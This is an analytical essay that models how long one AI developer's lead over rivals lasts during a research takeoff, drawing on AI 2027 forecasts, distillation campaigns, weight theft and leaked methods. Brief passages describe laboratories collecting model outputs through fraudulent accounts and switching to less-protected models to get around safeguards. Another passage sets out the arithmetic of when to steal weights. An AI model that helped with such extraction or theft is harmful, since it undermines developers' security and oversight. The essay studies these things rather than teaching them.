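The AI Futures Project now bases its forecast partly on the trend in coding speed. Lifland and colleagues report Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI made coding at AI companies about twice as fast in August 2026. Kokotajlo weighed METR's figure of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which he treats as close to a lower bound, against Anthropic's figure of 4 times. Lifland and colleagues have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping with research when AI 2027 begins, and reality is further behind the scenario on this measure than on most others.

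Kokotajlo extrapolates by assuming that the gain above normal speed, which is 1 when coding is twice as fast, doubles every five months. Anthropic's surveys suggest faster growth, since reported coding speed rose from 1.25 to 4 times normal in seven months. But the lower figure came from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the higher one from its technical staff more generally, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement. At Kokotajlo's rate, coding would go from twice to 20 times normal speed in about 21 months, which is roughly the point at which Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to replace all the human coders.

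If all research work went 20 times as fast, Redwood's formula would give a multiplier of 5.2, close to the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for the superhuman coder. But coding is only part of research, so unless AI also helps a lot with choosing and interpreting experiments by the time the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier is more likely to be below 5 than above it. If it were 2.5, the baseline takeoff would take 13 months.

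## How the timing of each milestone changes the lead

Kokotajlo and Lifland are much less certain about how much research separates their milestones than about how fast AI will do it. Their range for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier spans a factor of about 17, while their range for the time humans alone would need to get from that milestone to the next spans a factor of 165. An error in one multiplier changes the length of the takeoff by months, but an error in the human-only times can change it by years.

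### Shorter and longer stages

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. They put 15% on the first superhuman coder already being good enough, and 25% on engineers only having to build new training environments, which would take people about two years. They put 30% on the extra training needing so much more computing power that people must first find better algorithms, and 30% on the step needing a new scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. Each of the last two would take about five years, with a range from two to 15. If the step takes any time, their combined estimate is four years, with an 80% range from 1.5 to 10.

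The estimate for the next step ranges from 2.3 to 380 years because the method squares an uncertain factor. Getting from the median researcher, at ten years of accumulated effort, to the superhuman AI researcher could take between one and 25 more years. One more year brings the total to 11, a factor of 1.1, and multiplying that total by 1.1 squared for the next step adds only 2.3 years. With 25 more years, the total is 35, a factor of 3.5, and multiplying by 3.5 squared adds almost 400 years.

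The table applies the multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 to these ranges. In the last three rows, the first step is fixed at four years. The follower is as fast as the leader but three months behind. These figures are calculated from the forecast's inputs and are not reported in the forecast itself.

| Step | Human-only time | Time the leader needs | Follower's multiplier when the leader completes the step | Capability gap then, in human-only research |
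|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 1.5 years | 1.8 months | Below 5 | 1.6 to 2 years |
| | 4 years | 4.8 months | 7 | 3.1 years |
| | 10 years | 12 months | 12 | 4.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 2.3 years | 0.4 months | 8 | 5.2 years |
| | 19 years | 3.6 months | 29 | 18 years |
| | 380 years | 5.9 years | 181 | 53 years |

In the last row, the three-month lead is worth ten times as much human-only research as in the 2.3-year case, but the follower is in a far better position because it has done 86% of the step and works at almost three quarters of the leader's speed. In the 2.3-year case, the follower hasn't begun the step and works at about a thirtieth of the leader's speed. Measuring a gap in years of human research can therefore mislead when those years are worth very different amounts of progress.

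The forecast's simulation gives a range of about two weeks to 56 years for the second step. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with 380 human-only years, which would take about 15 calendar years even at a constant multiplier of 25.

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated this step. They expected it to need less human-only research (11.5 years) but more calendar time (one year). Their medians imply an average multiplier of about 12, less than half the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the start of the step. On these estimates, a three-month lead would cover a quarter of the step instead of most of it.

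The range of 2.4 to a million human-only years for the last step, to superintelligence, becomes a day and a half to about 1,700 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. If it were close to right, software research alone would not get either laboratory to superintelligence, and the race would depend on who could add more chips.

### When the lead is longer than the takeoff

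If all three steps are at the short end of their ranges, the whole takeoff lasts 2.3 months. A follower three months behind is three weeks away from a superhuman coder when the leader reaches superintelligence. This is the fast case in Bostrom's comparison of takeoff length with the gap between projects.

The capability gap at that moment is only about 6.4 years of human-only research, compared with 106 years on the median path, but it includes every milestone from the superhuman coder onwards. The follower's researchers still do much of the coding themselves, while the leader has an AI that is better than people at everything.

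Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a strong correlation between the lengths of the first two steps, so if one is short, the other is likely to be short too. In their simulation, which starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027, a tenth of the runs reach superintelligence by June 2027. On their assumptions, then, a three-month lead has roughly a 10% chance of being longer than the takeoff.

Brendan Halstead, who works on the newer model, thinks such fast takeoffs are less likely than a simulation suggests. Real research has more sequential steps than any model includes. AI Futures Project explains that in a quarter of the runs for the August 2026 forecast, Halstead set a minimum of six months for the time from automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. In those runs, a follower three months behind would always be at least halfway through that period when the leader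 finished it.

The longer the steps take, the more the follower's other characteristics, such as its research speed, affect the lead. If the first step would take humans alone ten years and the second 380, the takeoff lasts about seven years. A follower equal to the leader still finishes three months after it, but one that works at half the leader's speed throughout finishes more than seven years after it.

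### If the first superhuman coder can already do research

People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and choosing experiments may be easy for an AI that can already carry them out. This is one reason for the 15% chance that the first step takes no time. In that case, the leader's multiplier goes straight to 25, and the takeoff lasts 5.5 months instead of 10.3.

Suppose the follower builds the same kind of AI three months later. By then the leader has a multiplier of 103 and is almost 12 human-only years ahead, compared with a multiplier of 10 and a lead of 1.7 years on the median path. But when the leader reaches superintelligence, the gap is 106 years on both paths, because the leader's last three months are the same.

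Skipping the first step therefore opens the gap much earlier but doesn't make it larger at the finish. Skipping it matters more for rivals further back. On the median path, a laboratory six months behind is more than four months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes, but if both skip the first step, that laboratory hasn't started its takeoff by then.

### If the leader gets stuck

Suppose the leader builds a superhuman AI researcher in month 4.8 but then can't make further progress until it finds a key idea, which takes three months. When the leader gets stuck, the follower is 3.1 years of human-only research behind. The follower reaches the same point in month 7.8, just as the leader finds the idea, so the capability gap is briefly zero.

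What happens next depends on how long the follower is stuck. If it also needs three months, the leader is almost 12 years ahead by the time the follower gets moving again, and the lead is still three months. If the follower hears about the solution after one month, it is one month behind. If it hears at once, there is no lead left. In general,

new lead = old lead + time the follower is stuck − time the leader is stuck

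In month 7.8, the leader was far ahead if the follower had to find the solution alone, but the two laboratories were tied if the solution leaked. Comparing them that month would have shown a tie in either case.

### If the follower takes another route

A follower can also reach a later milestone first. For example, the leader's training method might produce excellent coders that need too many examples to become good researchers, while the follower's method doesn't. The follower gets its superhuman coder in month 3, three months after the leader, but that AI is also a superhuman researcher. The leader doesn't have a superhuman researcher until month 4.8. With the median inputs for the remaining steps, the follower reaches superintelligence in month 8.5 and the leader in month 10.3.

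If the leader has the better method instead, its lead grows from three months to 7.8 months. Neither result can occur if both laboratories pass the same points in the same order and at the same speed, as the derivation of a constant lead assumes.

The forecast's 15% is weak evidence of how often one laboratory would skip a step that the other has to take. Most of the reasons for that figure concern how coding and research skills are related, and they would probably apply to both laboratories. A reversal requires a real difference in method or data, which is more plausible if the follower does its own research than if it copies the leader.

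### The time it takes to train a model

All these calculations assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect the pace of progress to rise more smoothly. Most improvements have to wait for the next training run, which takes about three months, and AI will take over research tasks one by one while people do the rest.

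If each training run takes three months, only three can fit one after another in the 10.3 months of the median AI 2027 takeoff. For three new models to raise the research multiplier from 5 to 2,000, each would have to make research more than seven times as fast as the last did. A takeoff that quick would have to rely on shorter runs or frequent fine-tuning.

In an extreme version, every improvement takes three months to have any effect. With the median inputs and nothing already in training when the superhuman coder arrives, the takeoff then lasts about 23 months. An equal follower three months behind is still three months behind at the end. But when the leader finishes, the follower's multiplier is about 400 instead of 67, and the gap between their models is about 73 human-only years instead of 106. (This is a calculation, and less extreme delays would have smaller effects.)

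When training takes as long as the lead, the leader is exactly one model ahead. For example, if both are three months, a leader that starts a run in January finishes in April and immediately starts another. The follower starts its version of the January run in April and finishes in July, when the leader's next model is ready. With a one-month lead, the two laboratories would be using equivalent models for two months out of every three. With a six-month lead, the follower would always be two models behind.

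If the follower is three months behind and a training run takes three months, the follower already knows how to build the model that the leader has just started to use, and only has to train it. If it could finish the run in one month, for example by using more chips, its best model would be one month behind the leader's instead of three, even though its researchers would still be three months behind. So a follower may gain more from training faster than from having slightly better ideas, at least while the lead is about as long as a training run.

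### How the forecast dates have moved

The forecast dates for the milestones have also moved several times. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to a later note from the AI Futures Project, 2027 was still the single most likely year at publication, but the medians were somewhat later.

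The table's forecasts come from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). An automated coder is a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | When the forecasters expected it |
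|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland), 2033 (FutureSearch) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all authors) |

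The lead depends on the time between milestones rather than on their dates. If everyone's superhuman coder arrives two years later, an equal follower is still three months behind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with real events up to the end of 2025 and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and a three-month lead would be a smaller part of it.

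### Objections to the method

The April 2025 dates relied partly on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the last, even without AI helping with research.

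Critics objected most strongly to that curve. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length. An AI that could only do one-second tasks in March 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. The evidence for the curve was also thin. Horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that this came from few data points. Other curves fit those points about as well and give dates many years apart.

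The code also contained a plain error. The model was supposed to raise the research multiplier slowly at first, reaching 1.87 halfway through its rise from 1.1 to 8.5. The code used 3.06 instead, which made the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project answers an essay by titotal, a pseudonymous forum user who had called the models bad. The project accepts a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticism. It reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. It defends its modelling in general by arguing that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better.

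That defence is reasonable, but a correction of more than two years shows that the original dates deserved little confidence. The AI Futures Project later described "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need. By August 2026 it preferred the trend in coding speed, and used company revenue as another check. Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates, but the project admits that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured what it already believed.

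Within three months, new evidence suggested that the improved model had also underestimated the speedup. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. If algorithms supply between half and two thirds of progress, that implies a research multiplier of about 2 to 2.4. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

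Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched the new speedup, the median arrival date was February 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The spread between methods is still over a year, much longer than most estimates of one company's lead over another.

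Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and points out that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates greatly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical of the evidence. Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that doubling the usual growth in that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

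Tadepalli's other main objection is that going from a superhuman AI researcher to a more general AI may require data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. Faster AI research shows only that AI can automate AI research, and the November evidence doesn't show how long collecting that data would take. If the objection is right, the leader could automate its own research in 2027 and then spend months or years gathering data. Meanwhile, a follower a few months behind could automate its research and start gathering data too.

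## What followers gain from distillation, stolen weights and leaked methods

A follower can train a model on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model, or find out how the leader built it. In Gan's model, all copying is a single flow that closes a fixed share of the gap each month. In practice, these kinds of copying work at different speeds, and a leader can block some more easily than others.

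| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Some of the skills of a model it can put questions to | Chips for training, and a leader that sells access to its best model |
| Stolen weights | One complete model, as it was on the day of the theft | Chips to run it, and the methods for building its successor |
| Leaked methods | Knowledge of how to train or run better models | Chips and time to apply them |

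### Distillation reaches only what the leader sells

AI companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions. A rival can also distil a company's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

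MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, and Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start collecting a new model's answers almost at once. Most of the delay probably comes from training on them afterwards.

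Followers particularly want the reasoning that leads to a model's answers. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that reasoning ability helps with nearly every task, so a distilled model can improve even in fields that the collected exchanges barely cover. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful to a rival.

Followers can't distill a model the leader keeps to itself. The campaigns Anthropic described in September 2026 all targeted generally available models. The company had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If a leader uses a model internally for r months before selling it, and a follower needs d months to collect its answers and train on them, the copy arrives at least r + d months after the original.

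In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, Agent-3, in March 2027. It sells nothing comparable until July, when it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version. If a rival took two months to distil Agent-3-mini (an assumed figure), it would have an imitation of the weaker model in September, six months after OpenBrain had Agent-3. By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, which makes its algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain chose the four-month delay before release, and faster research doesn't shorten it.

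A leader that sells its best model right away also helps its rivals by letting them use it as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and advance its research on model architecture, while Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used it to write and filter training data. The derivation of a constant lead assumes that a laboratory's research speed depends on its own progress. A follower that uses the leader's model gets part of the leader's speedup early, which shortens the lead even if the follower never trains on the model's answers.

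The leader can also protect some skills and leave others exposed. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic reports that its safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those were less protected. When several companies are close to the lead, a follower can copy each skill from whichever company protects it least.

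### How much distillation has helped so far

Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
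| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two are SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic believes set up a reseller of American models to collect its customers' exchanges. Distillation is hard to stop by banning accounts when followers can buy transcripts, because the buyer may never deal with the leader directly.

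The number of reported exchanges has grown quickly. DeepSeek's two weeks of activity in July involved about 80 times as many exchanges as the whole campaign Anthropic disclosed in February. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. Anthropic later reported 151 million for May to July. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

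OpenAI has made similar accusations with fewer numbers. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, describes an effort, first observed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked parts of that effort to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

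None of these figures shows how many months a follower saves, because a laboratory might collect millions of exchanges and learn little from most of them. *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the strongest claim. It names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say distillation makes development "significantly" shorter, but don't estimate by how much.

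Parts of the advisory look careless. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither of those two was on sale by mid-2025. It also dates R1's release to early 2025, before the stated distillation period ended. DeepSeek may well have distilled all these models at some point, but the stated dates can't all be right.

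Anthropic has more direct evidence from its own experiments, in which distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected. Anthropic did not publish the size of the gains, and it competes with these laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

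A distilled model may be further behind than it looks. A White House memo by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, as summarised by ASIS International, warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If those products do worse on everything else, the benchmarks understate the leader's lead. Distillation also needs chips. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that it lowers some costs but doesn't remove the limits imposed by a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic adds that extracting answers on a large scale itself takes advanced chips.

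Researchers could estimate how much time distillation saves a follower by training two models on the same chips and the same original data, adding the leader's outputs for only one. The difference in performance, divided by the follower's usual monthly progress, would be the number of months saved. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, there is little to check Gan's figure of about 80% against.

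### The arithmetic of a theft

A follower that steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including any capabilities the leader hasn't released. But it gets only the version that existed at the time of the theft, while the leader keeps improving its models.

Suppose the follower steals the leader's newest model on date s and takes d months to get it working. After that, it covers the leader's next stages at k times the leader's speed, where k is the speed ratio. On a later date t, it stands where the leader stood on

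s + k × (t − s − d)

so the lead in months is

(1 − k) × (t − s) + k × d

If the follower needs one month to get the stolen model working and then progresses half as fast as the leader, it is 3.5 months behind half a year after the theft. If it progresses as fast as the leader, it stays one month behind.

Without the theft, a follower that was L months behind on date s would be L + (1 − k) × (t − s) months behind on date t. The theft therefore shortens the lead by L − k × d, however much time passes. If d is one month, a half-speed follower that was six months behind makes a one-time gain of 5.5 months. The theft doesn't raise k, so the lead then grows again at the same rate as before.

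The formula overstates what a thief gains, because it assumes that the follower can continue from where the leader was. To do that, the follower would have to know how the leader built the model. A follower with only the weights can use the leader's model for research, but it still has its own older methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that by stealing Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, China could speed up its research by nearly 50%. Chinese researchers would still have to make or steal the discoveries they had missed.

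### The theft in AI 2027

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, when the model is tripling the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. By August, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The formula gives a lag of 3.5 months, assuming that DeepCent takes one month to get Agent-2 working and that k is 0.5, to match DeepCent having half as many chips as OpenBrain.

Leaked methods could account for the other month and a half. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has followed OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, and it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before losing its last spy in August. Having half the chips also may not mean half the speed. A k of 0.8 with the same one-month delay would put DeepCent exactly two months behind.

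The theft has drawbacks for China. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, though the attacks do little immediate damage. By August, China expects to have to train its own models from then on. A follower that gains several months at once but loses its steady flow of secrets may not be better off in the long run.

### Stealing early or late

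In mid-2026 in the scenario, China's leaders must decide whether to steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-1 immediately or wait for a better model, which may be too well protected to steal. They believe they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security.

Under the formula, each month that a follower delays a theft shortens the lead by 1 − k months on any date after the delayed theft. Suppose China is six months behind in August 2026, has a k of 0.5, copies nothing else, and needs a month to get a stolen model working. If it steals Agent-1 that month, it will be 6.5 months behind in August 2027. If it waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027 instead, it will be 3.5 months behind. If it never steals a model, it will be twelve months behind.

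If the earlier theft was certain to work, then waiting until February therefore gives a shorter average lead in August 2027 only if the later theft has at least a 65% chance of success. (These figures are calculated, not taken from the scenario.) An equally fast follower gains nothing by waiting, because it ends up one month behind in either case and spends less time six months behind if it steals early.

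During a fast takeoff, the timing of a theft matters much more for a slow follower. The next table, again calculated from the AI 2027 forecast's inputs, uses its median path of 10.3 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Without stealing anything, the follower would reach superhuman coder three months after the leader. It works at half the leader's speed and takes a month to get stolen weights working.

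| Model the follower steals as soon as the leader has it | Follower's multiplier when the leader finishes | Gap then, in human-only research | Follower reaches superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 116 years | 13.3 months after the leader |
| Superhuman coder (month 0) | 22 | 114 years | 11.3 months after |
| Superhuman AI researcher (month 4.8) | 58 | 107 years | 6.5 months after |
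| Superintelligent AI researcher (month 8.3) | 316 | 84 years | 2.9 months after |

Stealing the superhuman coder saves the follower only two of the 13.3 months, because it must still do all the later research at half speed. A theft in month 8.3 saves more than ten months, but when the leader finishes, the follower still has research left that would take humans 84 years without AI.

An equally fast follower would finish one month after the leader instead of three, whichever model it stole. So theft helps most when the follower's main problem is slow research. The thefts that would help such a follower most come when the leader has the best AI to guard its servers.

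*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates how well security against theft might work. It uses RAND's five security levels, which range from keeping out amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It places OpenBrain at the third level in 2026, which is enough against criminal gangs but not against foreign intelligence agencies. It estimates that reaching the fifth level would take about 12 months, even with a major government effort and AI that is superhuman at cybersecurity.

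If that is right, a ten-month takeoff could end before the leader had secured its weights. Dean's estimate relies partly on anonymous polls at security workshops, where respondents largely agreed that companies would need government help.

### Leaked methods are easier to take and slower to use

Model weights take up terabytes, but a researcher may be able to explain an important training method in a short conversation. Dean estimates that a month's most valuable secrets would take about a million times less bandwidth to leak than a model. However, Dean's figures of one kilobyte for the secrets and two terabytes for the model give a ratio of two billion.

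Employees can also leak methods. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its algorithmic insights in late 2024, and expects 2,000 through 2026. Dean also assumes that up to 1% of these employees are leaking to the other side, or about 20 people at the peak. The starting rate of 0.5% is based roughly on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

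*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), similarly explains that valuable knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, so a company can't protect it by locking up a single file. The paper proposes five levels of protection built around compartmentalisation, which means letting each employee see only the insights their work requires.

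The lower levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The upper two might require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

A leaked method doesn't help until someone applies it. In AI 2027, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable project that could use them.

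A follower with fewer chips has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the leader discovers a better training method, immediately starts a three-month run, and the method leaks that same day. A follower with half as many chips needs six months for the same run, so it gets its model three months after the leader. It could train a smaller model sooner, but that model would be worse.

Some leaked methods help a follower sooner than this. If the leader finds a cheaper way to run existing models, a follower can use it within days or weeks. A follower may not need to train a new model to use a better way of choosing experiments. It could also use leaked methods to build on stolen weights, as China does in the scenario.

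Strict secrecy also slows the leader down, because researchers who can't talk freely miss ideas and repeat each other's work. Whether secrecy is worth the slowdown depends on the follower. Suppose security measures make the leader's research 20% slower, so that its takeoff lasts 12.8 months instead of 10.3. If they prevent all theft, the leader still finishes 10.7 months ahead of the half-speed follower in the table, compared with 2.9 months if that follower steals a superintelligent AI researcher.

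If the follower is equally fast and three months behind, the same measures cut the lead to less than two weeks, while a theft would cut it to one month. A leader that cared only about its lead over that rival would do better to accept the theft. But a leader might have other reasons to prevent one, such as keeping the model away from governments or criminals with no AI project of their own.

### Does copying speed up when research does?

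Kokotajlo has argued since 2019 that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they can't keep up with research that moves 100 times as fast. If a company needs a few months to reverse-engineer a rival's product, it will still need about that long during a takeoff, and by then the product will be obsolete.

Davidson disputed this when discussing whether one country could outgrow the world. Copying is also research, and it is easier because the copier can examine a finished product. Davidson saw no reason why AI that makes designing something from scratch 100 times as fast should speed up designing it from clues by less.

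Much of the disagreement disappeared when they found they had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might go almost 100 times as fast if both sides had equally good AI, but he had been thinking of a follower whose engineers had no such help. A follower with AI six months older than the leader's would copy at a speed somewhere between the two cases. On the AI 2027 path, when the leader's research goes 100 times as fast as it would with people alone, a project six months behind doesn't quite have a superhuman coder.

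The remaining difference comes down to how much of the copying has to go at human speed. This can be written as

copying time = h + c / m

where h is the part that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an engineer to change jobs, c is how long the technical work takes without AI, and m is how much faster the follower's AI makes that work. As an illustration, say that h is one month and c is two, so copying takes three months today.

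| Leader's research multiplier | Speedup of the follower's technical work | Copying time | What the leader does in that time, in human-only research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 months | 1 year |
| 100 | 100 | 1.02 months | 8.5 years |
| 100 | 5 | 1.4 months | 11.7 years |

In this example, Davidson is right about the delay, which falls by more than half even when the follower's AI is much worse than the leader's. But Kokotajlo is right about the gap, which grows enormously because the leader does more and more research during the one month of human delay. The gap stays the same size only if h is zero and the follower's AI is as good at copying as the leader's is at research.

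For distillation, h may be very small. MiniMax needed less than a day to start on a new model, and the rest is mostly automated collection and training, although training speed depends on chips as well as on AI. If the leader delays releasing its models, the delay acts like a long h that the follower can't shorten. For leaked methods, h includes recruiting someone and perhaps moving them to another company. For stolen weights, most of the human work may happen years beforehand, as it does in AI 2027.

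Leaks could also become rarer. Once AI does the research, fewer people need to know how it works, and Kokotajlo expects a leader to find it much easier to stop its AIs from leaking than to stop an industry full of people. Dean forecasts that the number of employees with access to the latest secrets will fall from 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and to about 100 by the end of that year. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but suspected that they account for only a small part of how advances spread, and that followers learn more from what leaders publish and sell. If so, followers' gains depend more on the leader's release policy than on its security.

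Other critics of the constant lead expect AI to help thieves more than it helps guards. Anthropic's September report offers some evidence that it helps thieves. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. In one case, attackers were stealing an enterprise software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A Russian espionage group that used AI throughout its operations worked out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software in several days.

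These cases suggest that AI can speed up both theft and the work of understanding what was stolen. But the victims were mostly ordinary companies and government offices, and the report doesn't describe anyone stealing the weights of a leading AI model. It also doesn't show how long each operation would have taken without AI. Defenders have AI too. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI monitor notices the theft of Agent-2, though too late to stop it, and Dean expects superhuman AI surveillance to help protect algorithmic secrets from the most capable states in 2028.

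Tracking the same kind of copying over several years would give better evidence. For each major advance, researchers would need to know when the leader first used it internally, when it was released or leaked, and when a follower had something equivalent. Comparing the delay before the release or leak with the delay after it would show whether the leader's secrecy or the follower's slowness was responsible for the lag. Experiments could help with the technical part by giving two teams the same description of an unpublished method, one team with current AI and one without, and measuring how long each took to get it working.

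How far behind a follower stays depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. Suppose copying takes three months when AI lets the leader do research at twice the speed of humans alone. The follower is then six months of human-only research behind. If the leader reaches ten times human-only speed and copying still takes three months, the gap grows to 30 months of human-only research. If copying also becomes five times faster, it takes about 18 days and the gap stays at six months.

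## How long leads between AI developers have lasted so far

AI did a growing share of the research at the leading companies during 2025 and 2026, so those two years are a test of the three views. If leads keep their length, a follower four months behind in early 2025 should still have been four months behind in late 2026, with a wider capability gap because each month now brings more progress. If leads lengthen, the follower should have been more than four months behind by then, and if copying shortens leads, less than four.

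The predicted changes are small because research had not sped up much. A follower with a speed ratio of 0.8 that copies nothing loses 2.4 months a year. A follower that only copies, closing 10.6% of the gap each month, would eventually go from 6.6 months behind to 5.6 if the leader's growth rose from 10% to 17% a month. Both figures are calculations, and the 1.7-fold rise matches Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. A test would have to measure lags to within a month or two to tell the views apart, and most available tests are less precise.

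### The leading companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is about four months of progress at the usual pace. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes both as the models that top the index.

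The four-month figure is a capability gap converted into time at the average speed of progress, which can differ a lot from the actual lead in months. Anthropic had released another model with a score of 169, Opus 5.5, in September, so it had been at OpenAI's 9 November level only six to ten weeks before that date.

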